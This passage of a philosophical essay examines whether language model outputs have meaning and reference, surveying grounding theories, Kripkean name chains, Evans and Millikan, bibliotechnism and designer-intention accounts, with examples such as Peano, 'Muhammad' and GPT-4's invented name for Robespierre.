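One can take the objection further with a logic gate whose output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. If we read high voltage as "true" and low voltage as "false", the gate computes "and". If we swap the readings, the same gate computes "or", because its output is then false only when both inputs are false. Adding gates for "or" and "not" doesn't settle which reading is correct, because swapping true and false throughout exchanges "and" with "or", leaves "not" unchanged, and preserves all the relations between them.

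A conceptual role theorist can answer that inference rules contain more than the table does, since they are rules about what to *accept* given other things we accept. This distinguishes the two readings only if something in the system counts as accepting a claim. We can often tell what people accept from what they do. Someone who accepts that it is raining and cold, for example, takes an umbrella and a coat. It is less clear what would count as accepting a claim in a system that only predicts text, since it will predict lies and fiction as readily as sincere statements.

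The objection depends partly on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's wider case that chatbot output is meaningless. They rely on their earlier arguments to claim that the sentences a model joins with "and" have no content. Someone who thinks that all words get their meanings together, from a single network of roles, will reply that those sentences get their content the same way "and" does.

### Would a richer structure be enough?

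An electrical panel can match the four-row truth table for "and", but no panel in an ordinary building matches the relations among all the words of English. So perhaps "and" is ambiguous only in isolation, and a large enough structure would fit only the world that people talk about.

Language models do seem to learn a lot of structure. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe experiments in which Patel and Pavlick tested GPT-3, a model from 2020 trained only on text. They gave it the numerical codes computers use for some colours, such as [255, 0, 0] for red, and asked it for the codes of others. It did well. In a similar test with directions, they drew a grid of text characters with one special character in it, and gave the model a few examples of which positions counted as left, right, north or south. GPT-3 could apply the terms to new grids, even when the researchers had rotated the directions,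 and its mistakes were the kind a person might make. Another group studied 12 models trained only on text and 14 trained only on images, and was able to learn fairly precise linear mappings from one kind of model's vectors to the other's.

The colour result could partly reflect memory, since many websites list colour codes. Memory is a less plausible explanation for the result on rotated grids, in which "north" no longer points up the page. But the model still needed the examples to learn which way north was. The relations among the words don't determine this, since north is opposite south and next to east however we turn the grid.

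There is also a general reason to doubt that adding structure could be enough. Suppose a model's vector for "orange" lies between its vectors for "red" and "yellow". This matches the order of the colours, but it equally matches Lisbon, Madrid and Barcelona, since Madrid lies between the other two. With thousands of words, such coincidences become very unlikely if we count only familiar relations, like similarity in colour and distance on a map. But if any relation counts, we can always construct a match by assigning each word a different object, chosen however we like, and calling two objects "related" whenever their words are. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman made this kind of objection to the idea that we know only the structure of the physical world.

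It is natural and reasonable to exclude such artificial relations, but we then have to explain why distances between a model's vectors stand for similarities between colours rather than for some other non-artificial relation with the same pattern. More structure leaves fewer alternatives, perhaps only one. It still doesn't explain why fitting something should make the vectors about it, since a map of an imaginary island isn't about a real island that happens to have the same coastline.

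### Vector grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that structure isn't enough, except perhaps for words like "and". They call the modern form of Harnad's question the vector grounding problem, because language models calculate with vectors instead of symbols. They distinguish five things that researchers have meant by "grounding". For the word "dog", these are:

- referential grounding, a connection between a representation of the word and actual dogs;
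- sensorimotor grounding, a connection with representations of how dogs look, sound and feel;
- relational grounding, a connection with other words, such as "pet" and "furry";
- communicative grounding, in which two speakers make sure that they are talking about the same thing;
- epistemic grounding, a connection with stored information about dogs, for instance in a database.

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds of grounding connect representations to further representations, whose content also needs explaining. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, accepts this part of the argument but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

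This implies that Harnad's appeal to the senses was incomplete. To show why, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth. A network then learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. It would have rich representations of how dogs look and sound, but, like a language model, it would only have learned to continue records made by others. It wouldn't automatically represent dogs themselves in addition to patterns in the recordings.

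On their view, which draws on standard theories of how brain states get content, an internal state is about something if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire. And, as Dretske required, evolution or learning must have selected it *because* it carries that information. The second condition is meant to explain error. Smoke can't be wrong about fire, but a brain cell whose function is to detect edges can misfire when there is no edge.

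Text can satisfy the information condition indirectly, since the people who write about uranium have causal connections with it or have learned from others who do. For the selection condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 summary for the Brains Blog relies mainly on the training that follows text prediction. Suppose people rank a chatbot's answers partly by whether they are true. When the question is about the capital of Spain, they prefer "Madrid" to "Barcelona", and training on that preference strengthens whatever internal states led to "Madrid". Those states would then persist because they carry information about Spain, and the model would be misrepresenting Spain if it printed "Barcelona".

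They are more tentative about text prediction alone, which they think may be enough in limited domains such as board games. There, models trained only to predict legal moves have developed internal states that track the positions of the pieces and affect the predictions.

The argument from training has a difficulty, because people reward answers they *believe* are true. If they all thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would favour "Sydney". We could say that the model's job was to state the facts and its training was faulty, or that its job was to say what its raters believed and it did this perfectly. Theories of animal representation face the same problem. A frog snaps at flies, but also at small pellets, and it is hard to say whether its visual system has the job of detecting flies or small moving things. The problem makes it harder to say what machines represent, but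 it isn't a special reason to deny that they represent anything.

The conditions may also be too easy to meet. In a comment on the Brains Blog summary, Wojciech Kryszak asks how language models differ from ordinary industrial controllers, which people also adjust until their internal states guide them to the right result. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that some controllers have states with content, since they say a system can have such states without having a mind or understanding language. But then grounding, as they define it, wouldn't give a chatbot the communicative intentions that Bender and Koller thought meaning required.

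*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the final version of their article, still concludes that a model can meet both conditions without images or a body. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) suggests that if language models achieve reference at all, they do so through relations between words. People's efforts to refer to things have left patterns in how words are combined, and training turns these patterns into stable numerical relations inside the model. This would explain how the information gets into the model, but not which relations are about what.

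### Learning words from a child's recordings

Some systems learn words in a way closer to Harnad's proposal. In 2024 Vong, Wang, Orhan and Lake published *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*. They used recordings from the SAYCam collection, made with a camera on one child's head. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) summarises the design. The model received video frames paired with transcripts of what adults said to the child. Training was contrastive, meaning it moved the vectors for a frame and its accompanying words closer together and pushed mismatched pairs apart. The model learned to connect words with the things they refer to, and could apply some of them to examples it hadn't seen.

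This result came from a single child, partly because people had to transcribe the speech by hand. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, used automatic transcription to get seven times as much training data. They built separate training and test sets for three children, recorded between the ages of 6 and 32 months, so they could repeat the work with each child.

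The recordings are difficult to learn from because adults talk to small children only some of the time, and often mention an object, such as a ball, when it is out of view or half hidden among other toys. *Objects Before Words* (2026) describes a model, BabyMind, that first divides the video into possible objects and follows them for a short time around each utterance. It then matches the words with this whole group of objects instead of with a single frame. In a forced-choice test, where the model picks the image that goes with a word, BabyMind's accuracy was 2.6 percentage points higher than the 2024 model's.

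The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers objected in 2025 that such models learn too differently from children to tell us anything about children's minds. For example, a child doesn't experience the same two years over and over in a random order. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* answers this particular point with a model that goes through the recordings once, in chronological order, and still learns what some words refer to. Bowers's objection matters less if we only want to know whether a machine's words can have content, since a machine could represent balls without having learned about them as a child does.

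These models can do part of what the octopus couldn't. Given the word "ball" and a few pictures, a model can often choose the picture with the ball in it. But the test doesn't show that its "ball" is about balls. A model could do well by responding to round patches of colour, or to the carpet on which the child usually played. Success with new balls in new surroundings makes the carpet explanation less likely, but the word could still be about round patches in pictures rather than balls. Harnad himself thought that a stored image doesn't mean the thing it depicts, any more than the image in a camera does. He also thought that applying the right name to a category wasn't enough for meaning unless the system could combine names into sentences.

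Coelho Mollo and Millière think it also matters what the training selects for. The 2024 model's training rewarded it for matching frames with speech, and nothing happened to the model if it mistook a balloon for a ball. They think the case is stronger for recent robots whose training connects seeing with acting. If training preserves a robot's internal states because they help it pick up balls, those states are more plausibly about balls than about patterns in its camera image.

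Head-camera recordings could help a model learn a small part of the vocabulary, such as "ball" and "spoon", but would hardly help with "capital" or "justice". They also couldn't show it the mathematician Peano, who died in 1932, but almost no one who uses his name today ever saw him in person either.

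## Reference handed down through human use

In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), the philosopher Saul Kripke explained how people can talk about Peano, or anyone else they have never met. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends. The friends mention him to others, and the name passes along a chain of speakers. Someone who hears of Richard Feynman at the far end of such a chain may know only that Feynman is a famous physicist. He couldn't tell Feynman from Murray Gell-Mann, another famous physicist, and may have forgotten who told him the name. When he uses the name, he still refers to Feynman, because the chain leads back to Feynman.

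Kripke argued against the view, which he found in Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, that a name refers to whoever fits the description speakers associate with it. Koch gives an example in Kripke's style in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*. Martha, who has lived on a remote Pacific island, first hears of Barack Obama when a conspiracy theorist tells her that he wasn't born in the United States. If she then repeats this or asks who Obama is, she is talking about Obama, even though the only thing she has heard about him is false.

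On this account, someone first attaches a name to a person, either by pointing or by giving a description, and other people then pass the name on. Kripke added that the receiver must intend, when he learns the name, to use it with the same reference as the person he heard it from. If he hears "Napoleon" and decides to use it as a name for his pet aardvark, he doesn't meet this condition, so when he later says that Napoleon is hungry, he isn't talking about the emperor. The condition resembles Kaplan's requirement that a speaker intend to repeat a word, but it concerns what the name stands for.

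### Luke, the ants and the language model

Mandelkern and Linzen apply this account to language models. In one of their examples, Luke, who is taking a logic class, reads a very short article that says only that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete, which Gödel actually proved. Luke texts the claim to a friend. He has said something false about Peano, even though his one substantive belief about Peano describes Gödel. If ants at a picnic happen to trace the same sentence in the sand, they haven't said anything about anyone. Knowledge can't explain the difference, since Luke knows almost nothing about Peano. His words are about Peano because his use of the name leads back to Peano.

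Suppose a language model trains on the same article and prints the same sentence. A sceptic will say that the model has received only forms, and that forms don't determine what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the training text consists of forms "with particular histories of referential use". Those histories may give the model's words their reference even though the model has no access to them. Luke has no access to the history of "Peano" either, and he is wrong about the person it leads back to.

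They also use Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but their words referred to different liquids. Similarly, two language models trained on the writings of the two planets from that period could have the same parameters, and on this view their "water" would still refer to different liquids. If so, we can't find out what a model's words refer to just by looking inside the model.

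Mandelkern and Linzen find it a tricky question whether a model's "Peano" is connected to Peano by the right kind of chain, so they don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. Their main evidence for the connection is that chatbots converse in apparently ordinary ways, and so seem to belong to our speech community. This evidence is weak because someone who thinks the words refer to nothing would expect the same fluent conversation.

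They end with Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and sends messages from his brainwaves. He learns to write "Get me out of here!" and, like Luke, that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. He plausibly refers to Peano, so isolation from the world doesn't prevent a word from referring. But Izzy has a mind, and presumably wants to get out, so we can't tell from his case whether a machine without wants or intentions could do the same.

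### What the aardvark shows

Many English speakers, including Putnam by his own admission, can't tell an elm from a beech. Their word "beech" still refers to beeches, so if one of them calls an elm a beech, she has said something false. Putnam explained this by saying that ordinary speakers defer to experts, using the word for whatever the experts apply it to. Deferring seems to require an intention to do so.

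Mandelkern and Linzen consider several versions of this requirement. They reject the version on which a speaker must intend to refer to whoever fits her beliefs, because that would make Luke refer to Gödel. They also reject requiring her to think about her speech community and its use of the name, since many speakers refer successfully without doing so. They find a weaker requirement more plausible, on which she must implicitly treat herself as part of a community and intend to use the word as it does. A small child can meet this requirement, but ants can't. They leave open whether language models can, but warn against holding machines to a higher standard than children.

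As intentionalists, Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept what Mandelkern and Linzen say about Luke, because he intends to use "Peano" as the article used it. Mallory had already objected that no such intention connects a bot's words to its training text.

Koch assumes that language models have no mental states, and tries to show that their words refer anyway. He asks whether a speaker needs an intention about a name's reference when she learns the name or every time she uses it, and whether she must intend to keep the reference or merely not intend to change it. For later uses, he thinks it is enough that she doesn't intend to change it, because people use names automatically. A woman who mutters "Feynman" in her sleep has no intention about whom the name refers to, but it still seems to refer to the physicist.

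Learning a name is different, since something has to connect the learner's future uses with other people's past ones. Koch says that in human beings, an intention to use the name as others do can make this connection. In a language model, training makes it, because developers build the model to use words as the people who wrote the training texts did. The purpose of Kripke's condition was to exclude people like the aardvark's owner, who take a name and use it for something else. Koch thinks that a language model can't do this, so it doesn't need the intention to use the name as others do.

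The aardvark case gives Koch some support. The owner intends to name his pet, so the case shows that an intention can break a chain, but not that a chain can't continue without one. To show that, we would need someone who learned a name without any intention about what it refers to, and whose later uses of it didn't refer to anything. Such a person is hard to find. The sleeping woman isn't an example, because she learned Feynman's name while she was awake.

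But Koch is wrong that the way developers build language models keeps the models from using old names for new things. A chatbot asked for a short story may call the heroine Sarah Miller. The name comes from its training text, where it belonged to real women, but the story isn't about any of them. Or suppose a user says she has an aardvark called Napoleon and asks what to feed him. If the chatbot replies "Napoleon will need ants and termites", the sentence isn't about the emperor.

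Koch can deal with these cases without attributing intentions to the machine. He already allows that a chatbot could pick up a name from a user's message. People also write stories and name pets, and their writing usually makes clear when they are doing this. A model that continues their ways of writing will therefore sometimes use "Napoleon" for the emperor and sometimes for an aardvark, depending on the text it has received. However, this means that training alone doesn't preserve a name's reference, which also depends on the rest of the conversation.

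### Koch and Green

Green replied that Koch's argument was "needlessly controversial". Koch had written that models apply words in "just the same way" as the texts they learned from. Green objected that models represent words by vectors computed from statistics, and people don't seem to learn words that way. He added that models and people do different things with words. A person can look at a beach ball and call it red, or apologise for losing it. A text-only model can't see the ball, and Koch doesn't credit it with the sophistication needed to apologise.

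Green also thought that Koch had overlooked implicit intentions, the kind that guide us when we walk or eat. Suppose a woman mentions Obama several times and then says that she had no intention of referring to anyone. We would begin to doubt that she had referred to him, yet she meets Koch's requirement, because she never intended to use the name in a new way. The objection is reasonable if the question is whether *she* referred to Obama. But Koch's argument is only about whether the name referred to him, and it is less clear that we would doubt that.

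Green's own argument relies on phatic acts instead of chains. A phatic act, a term from the philosopher J. L. Austin, is the act of uttering words as part of a language and in accordance with its grammar. Green performed one when he uttered the Swahili sentence about the dog without knowing what it meant. He thinks language models perform them too, because there is strong evidence that they are sensitive to grammar. Words in a phatic act keep their conventional meaning, so on his view a model's names refer to whatever they conventionally refer to. The argument also covers words such as "every" and "or", which nobody introduced by pointing at something.

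In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch replies that he never claimed that models process words as people do. His claim was only that developers build them to continue human ways of using names, by whatever mechanism. He also argues that a name's reference doesn't depend on the other things a speaker can do. Someone who couldn't apologise or give warnings could still refer to people by name.

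Koch then argued that Green's account needs intentions after all. Austin said that to perform a phatic act, a speaker must utter words "as belonging to" a language, and Koch takes this to mean that she must intend them to belong to it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Indrek Reiland, in which an English speaker coughs and the noise sounds exactly like "go". She hasn't performed a phatic act, and Reiland says this is because she lacked the right intention. But her cough also had nothing to do with the English word, and Green gave the same kind of explanation for why the dust on his countertop contained no Swahili. Both explanations fit the example, so it doesn't show which is correct.

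Koch faces a further difficulty. He argued that training can take the place of the intention Kripke required. If so, it seems training could also take the place of the intention Austin required, since training makes a model's output English rather than random letters. Green could borrow this reply, but he would then be relying on a claim about how models work much like the one he found controversial.

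Koch's other objection is more effective. Suppose he makes up a name at random, "Buguhajorishka", and someone somewhere happens to have it. Koch knows English grammar, but he clearly hasn't referred to this person, so grammatical skill can't be what connects a name with its bearer. Green could answer that Koch only made a noise, and didn't use a name that was already part of a language. This is a good answer, but it makes the history of the name important again. The person's mother could make the same noise, but hers would come from earlier uses of the name.

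I think the two positions are closer than they appear in the exchange. Conventional meaning explains what "Feynman" contributes to a sentence, and a chain of uses explains how the name got that meaning and how it reached a particular speaker or machine.

### Sources of information and lineages of words

Kripke's condition has another weakness, which is that a name's reference can change even when speakers intend to preserve it. The philosopher Gareth Evans gave the example of "Madagascar", which once referred to part of the African mainland. Marco Polo intended to use the name as others did, but he misunderstood what he had heard and applied it to the island, which it now refers to.

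Evans suggested in 1973 that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information speakers associate with it, which need not be the thing that best fits the information. Most of what people now associate with "Madagascar" comes from the island, and would still come from there even if much of it were false.

Cappelen and Dever took up this idea in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). They thought existing theories of reference were too closely tied to human beings, and proposed to remove whatever is peculiar to us and keep the general pattern. For a model's "Peano", this would mean finding the dominant source of the information that went into the model under that name. If most of it came from Peano, by way of people who met him or read his work, the name refers to Peano, even if the model has no intention to defer to anyone.

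Evans was thinking of information that people believe or know. Koch points out that a notebook or a computer can hold the same information, and suggests that a model's counterpart is its stored data about which words occur near the name. This may be too generous to models, since a notebook holds information but doesn't use names. It is also unclear how to measure which source dominates in a model whose training adjusted the same parameters for every name at once. But often one source will clearly dominate, and nearly everything written about Peano, for example, is about one mathematician.

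Grindrod, in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, prefers Evans's later work, which distinguishes the producers of a naming practice from its consumers. Producers have dealings with the person and can recognise him, so they can add new information about him. Consumers only use what producers have supplied. We are all consumers of the name "Aristotle", yet we refer to him as successfully as his friends did. Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of every name they use. This partly supports the sceptics, because text-only models do nothing to keep names connected with people and depend on those who do.

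He cites models' success at labelling names as evidence that they have stored the right information. In "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS", for example, a model can label Barbara as a person, the UK as a place and the NHS as an organisation. This shows only that the model can sort names by the kind of thing they stand for, not that it has information about a particular Barbara. The detailed and flexible answers that chatbots give about famous people are better evidence.

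Evans still required speakers to intend to take part in one naming practice rather than another. Grindrod drops this requirement and so needs another way to deal with names that several people share.

Grindrod also considers Millikan's theory, in which meaning depends even less on the speaker's mind. In her view, a word belongs to a lineage of copies, which people keep reproducing because the word is useful to both speakers and hearers. An utterance gets its meaning from this lineage, whatever the speaker is thinking. For instance, a declarative sentence has the function of giving hearers true beliefs, and it keeps that function even when nobody believes it. Grindrod argues that a language model's words belong to the same lineages, because its training makes it sensitive to what led people to use each word where they did.

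He denies this of a much simpler program that looks only at the previous word and prints the one that most often follows, because it captures too little of why people used the words. But Millikan counted a parrot's "hello" as the English word, and the simple program copies people's words just as the parrot does. If copying is enough, the program's words are English too. If a word's usefulness must help explain why it occurs, the theory doesn't seem to specify precisely how much it must explain.

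Both of these theories are about words, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière's is about a system's internal states. Grindrod thinks their theory fails for models that have learned only to predict text. Such a model could do equally well with an elaborate artificial language whose words had never stood for anything, so its training doesn't seem to be aimed at the world. This example isn't a problem for an account based on history. The artificial words would refer to nothing because nobody had ever used them to refer, while the same program trained on English would print words that people have long used to refer to things.

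### Baggio and Murphy's rejoinder

Baggio and Murphy are internalists, who explain meaning by what goes on in people's minds. In *On the referential capacity of language models*, they first object that Mandelkern and Linzen discuss only names and words for natural kinds, such as "water". The history of "democracy" or "love" doesn't lead back to a thing that someone could have pointed to. "Here" and "now" refer to the speaker's place and time, and it is unclear where a language model is.

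Koch's argument covers more words than this complaint suggests. He extends it to social kinds such as money, because people can introduce "money" by pointing to examples and meaning anything of the same type. Perhaps they could do the same with "democracy". But he can't extend it to "here". When a chatbot prints "It's cold in here", a chain of earlier uses may supply the rule that "here" stands for the speaker's location, but not the location itself.

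Baggio and Murphy also doubt that the pieces of text in a language model have the right kind of history. GPT-4 divides "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and nobody has ever used "lessness" to refer to anything. But this doesn't show that the whole word lacks a history. When someone types "Feynman" one letter at a time, the name refers to the physicist even though none of its letters do.

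Their deeper objection is that only people refer, not words. The ants' trail and Luke's message give a reader the same data. In their view, the difference lies in the reader, who suspects that Luke meant something. They support this by imagining a model trained only on ant trails that happened to spell English sentences. It could be as fluent as a model trained on Wikipedia, and they think it obvious that nothing of philosophical interest would follow.

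Mandelkern and Linzen can agree that the ants' model would refer to nothing, because its training text has no history of referential use. So the example fits their view at least as well as it fits Baggio and Murphy's. The reader's suspicions don't explain the difference between Luke and the ants very well either. If the reader wrongly believed that a friend had scratched the trail in the sand, the ants still wouldn't have said anything about Peano.

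Baggio and Murphy want to keep calling chatbot output true or false. If a model prints that Peano taught in Bologna, they want the public to be able to call this false, and not merely false on some reader's interpretation. They suggest we might count the character a chatbot plays, rather than the model itself, as a member of our linguistic community. It is hard to see how this helps on their own view, since they hold that reference requires someone with intentions and that a simulated character only appears to have them.

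### The many people called Muhammad

"Peano" is an easy example because one mathematician is by far the best-known person with the name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise the case of "Muhammad", which a great many people share. Chains of use lead back to each of them, and the training text contains links from many of these chains. When a chatbot prints "Muhammad", history alone doesn't determine which chain that use belongs to, whereas a human speaker's intention seems to determine it.

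The surrounding text also often settles what an ambiguous word refers to. In a sentence about Muhammad beating George Foreman in Kinshasa, the name refers to the boxer Muhammad Ali, and in one about Muhammad being born in Mecca and receiving the Quran, it refers to the prophet. Mandelkern and Linzen make this point with "Kim won't eat the kiwi", where "kiwi" could mean the fruit or the bird. To tell which is meant, one can look at the nearby words, at the model's embedding for "kiwi", or at whether the model assigned a high probability to the names of other birds at that point.

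With a human speaker, however, these are only clues to what she means. In the middle of a conversation about boxing, someone might say "Muhammad came round this morning" and mean her neighbour. Listeners who think of Ali will have misunderstood her. If a chatbot has no intentions, the text can't be evidence of what it means, so the text itself has to make the name refer to Ali. Grindrod mentions a view that could help, on which later events, such as how the conversation continues, can partly determine what a name referred to.

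The surrounding sentences can help determine whom "Muhammad" refers to without bringing back the theory that Kripke rejected. They can select one of the chains that already exist for the name, and that chain then determines the person. If a name instead referred to whoever fit the surrounding sentences, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" would be about Gödel. But no chain for "Peano" leads to Gödel, so he isn't a candidate, however well he fits.

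Some cases will remain unsettled. A chatbot might conflate two people and print that Aristotle studied under Plato and made a fortune in shipping, which is partly about the philosopher and partly about Aristotle Onassis. Green accepts that there may sometimes be no fact about which Aristotle a model's output concerns, and thinks this is no worse than the ambiguity in human speech. Mandelkern and Linzen similarly allow that models may belong to many speech communities at once, which could leave much of their reference indeterminate.

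In the extreme case, someone asks a chatbot for any short sentence containing a first name, and it prints "Muhammad is a doctor." Nothing in the text favours one Muhammad over another, so the name seems to refer to nobody. The name would also refer to nobody if the sentence appeared in a grammar book, yet any reader could understand the sentence. The example gives us a reason to deny that the chatbot has made a definite claim about someone, but not to deny that "Muhammad" refers when the text does favour one person.

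Suppose a user types that her brother Muhammad has just qualified as a doctor, and asks for a toast. The chatbot prints "Muhammad has worked for this for years." Her brother may not appear anywhere in the training text, in which case no chain that passes through it leads to him. If the name refers to him, it does so because she introduced him and meant him when she typed it, so the user's intention settles the reference, not the machine's.

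## Meaning borrowed from authors, designers and readers

When a user asks a chatbot to write a toast to her brother Muhammad, the name in the toast refers to him because she used it to refer to him. The chatbot's words could also get meaning from the authors whose text it was trained on, the designers who built it for a purpose, or the readers who interpret its output. If any of these people can supply the meaning, the output could be meaningful even if the machine has no mind.

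### Libraries and photocopiers

The psychologist Alison Gopnik regards language models as a cultural technology, like the library or the printing press, that passes on what people have already worked out. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, develop this into a view they call bibliotechnism, which adds that the models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the name refers to the poet. It also refers to him in every printed copy of the page, and even in a photocopy that a faulty machine makes when a loose page blows into it. Lederman and Mahowald call the biographer's meaning basic and the copies' meaning derivative. Derivative meaning is narrower than Searle's derived intentionality, because a copy gets its meaning from an earlier inscription and not from whoever interprets it.

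But chatbots, unlike copiers, print sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald consider simpler programs. One copies out single words picked at random from its training text. Each word keeps its meaning, like the slips from the cut-up newspaper, but Lederman and Mahowald think the string as a whole means nothing, even if it happens to read "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Another program takes a sentence and replaces each name in it with a different name from its training text, so it might turn the Shakespeare sentence into "Plato was born in 1564". Perhaps nobody has ever considered this claim, but it is false, so it must be meaningful. The name and the rest of the sentence come from different places, and the program reliably preserves the grammar that joins them.

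Grammar isn't enough in general, because swapping words can also produce grammatical nonsense, such as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail". Lederman and Mahowald therefore appeal to intelligibility. A string is intelligible in English if someone could understand an occurrence of it in line with the conventions of English. The stanza on the beach is intelligible in this sense, so intelligibility alone doesn't make marks meaningful. The process that produced them must also be causally sensitive to the intelligibility of the text that went into it. A rough test has two parts:

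1. If the training text were intelligible, would the program reliably produce intelligible text?
2. If the training text were gibberish, would the program reliably produce gibberish?

For a language model, the answer to both questions is yes. The random-word program fails on the first question because it turns intelligible books into gibberish. The waves fail because they would leave the same marks whatever anyone had written. On this account, a chatbot's sentences are derivatively meaningful because their words come from earlier uses and fit together as they do because the training text was intelligible.

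The test doesn't depend on what the program responds to internally. A photocopier responds to patches of ink, but its copies still contain words. This is a good answer to the complaint that language models work with meaningless fragments such as "lessness".

### A community with other meanings

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* accepts that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, but only because the copier preserves what Carson wrote. A handwritten copy could lose her meaning if it were careless enough. A photograph of an ant's trail means no more than the trail does.

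Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a language model preserves meaning. They imagine a community whose language has the same syntax as English but very different meanings, and suppose that its writings have the same statistical patterns as ours. A model trained on those writings would plausibly have the same parameters and print the same strings. They conclude that language models are sensitive to statistical patterns that usually accompany intelligibility, not to intelligibility itself.

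It isn't obvious that such a community could exist. If people used "It's raining" to mean that dinner is ready, they would write it next to different sentences than we do. Even if we allow the example, it changes only what the sentences mean, not whether they are intelligible. Members of this community would understand both their own writing and the model's output, so intelligible text still leads to intelligible text. A photocopier would also make the same marks from their page as from ours, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't infer that photocopies are meaningless.

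Their remark that a copier doesn't change the text is more damaging. Carson settled what her sentences meant before anyone copied them, but nobody has done that for a program's new sentence. "He noticed a weird racket in the closet" makes sense whether the racket is a noise or a piece of sports equipment, so a program could pass the test perfectly without anything determining which word it had printed. A photocopy of the sentence gets its meaning from one original, while training mixes every use of "racket" into the same parameters. The test gives us a reason to think that chatbot output is meaningful, but not a way to tell which meaning an ambiguous sentence has.

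### A new name for Robespierre

Lederman and Mahowald themselves raise another difficulty for bibliotechnism. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person, and give only true facts, so they could try to guess who it was. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the Reign of Terror, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But presumably nobody in the training text called him that, so the name can't have inherited its reference from an earlier use.

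They also propose a task in which a model draws a picture with keyboard characters, names its parts, and then uses those names to describe the picture. If the model succeeds, the names refer to things that didn't exist until it drew them.

On the usual view, people introduce a name by intending to use it for someone. If GPT-4 intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, this view explains how the name refers to him. Lederman and Mahowald take the case as some evidence that language models have intentions. They use an undemanding notion of intention, on which a system has an intention if attributing it explains the system's behaviour well.

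Perhaps the user supplies the intention instead, by intending the new name to stand for whomever the answer describes. They reply with a case in which a random prompt generator happens to produce the same request. They think the answer would still refer to Robespierre, though no user intended anything. This is less convincing than their original case because, on their own account, a request made of random words isn't a meaningful request, so it is hard to be confident about what the answer means. They also have some sympathy with the view that most chatbot output is meaningful but these invented names aren't, although accepting it means denying that some apparently meaningful text is meaningful.

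Stone and Stojnić think the case gives no reason to attribute intentions to the machine, because a human player's intentions wouldn't determine the reference either. Suppose a friend gives you the same description of Marion Starlight, but she has Paul Barras in mind, another politician of the period, because she has muddled her French history. They hold that her words are still about Robespierre. Similarly, if she draws a rooster and a frog and says "Ted is the rooster and Fred is the croaker", Ted is the rooster, even if she meant it the other way round.

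The Barras example can be read differently. If you guess "Robespierre" and your friend says "No, it's Barras", you will protest that her clues were wrong, because Barras never went to the scaffold. But they were wrong only if she was talking about Barras. If "Marion Starlight" named whoever fitted the description, her clues were correct and she was wrong about the answer to her own riddle. She also intended the name to stand for a real person, so at most the example shows that she can refer to Robespierre without intending to refer to him in particular.

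GPT-4's answer may be an easier case than the friend's, because there is no Barras to compete with the description. A description can determine whom a new name stands for, as when the police used "Jack the Ripper" for whoever had committed certain murders. But the police decided to use the name this way, so explaining "Marion Starlight" without intentions would require a substitute for that decision, such as the instruction in the user's prompt.

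### Form letters and thermostats

A bank's computer sends letters that nobody at the bank has read, but nobody doubts that they mean something. Stone and Stojnić explain that such cases are fairly easy because, as with the railway sign, people designed the system so that its words would report the information in its records. Similarly, the engineers of a program that writes weather reports have worked out how to put figures from a weather simulation into grammatical sentences.

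The designers don't need to think about each reader. The "you" in a bank's letter refers to the customer who receives it, though the designers have never met her. Similarly, the "you" on a billboard that reads "Jesus loves you" refers to drivers whom the billboard's owners will never meet.

A chatbot generally has no such figures to put into words. When ChatGPT offered to help Amanda Guinzburg with "those pieces", it seemed to refer to her essays, but no designer had decided that it should mention them or call them "those pieces". The contrast is less sharp when a chatbot retrieves a document and summarises it, since the answer then has some information to convey, although nobody has decided which words will convey it.

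Wheeler argues in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* that designers' intentions are enough to give a machine's words meaning. He imagines that he and his son, both called Samuel, share an email account, where their bank sends messages addressed to "SAMUEL". Each message refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank has either man in mind. Wheeler meant himself when he filled in the bank's form, and the bank and its customers share a general intention that such names should refer to particular people. His thermostat has no intentions, but it displays a truth when it shows "The temperature is 70.3 F", because its makers designed it to do so. Wheeler thinks ChatGPT's sentences are likewise true or false, because its designers intended it to give true and relevant answers. He borrows Millikan's term "proper function" for what a thing is supposed to do.

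Wheeler rejects Koch's view that training connects a model's names to human chains of reference. He thinks training uses people's writing only as data about sequences of words, much as someone might count the "and"s in a philosophy book without caring what the book says. Some of his evidence is ChatGPT's own description of how it works. This evidence is weak because ChatGPT mostly repeats published descriptions of such systems, and Wheeler agrees that it would be crazy to assume ChatGPT can introspect.

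He does agree with Koch that the human origin of the training text matters. If an exact duplicate of a language model arose by accident, without training on human writing, he thinks it wouldn't provide truths. But the duplicate has no designers either, so we can't tell from this example whether its output lacks meaning because nobody designed it or because it has no history with human language.

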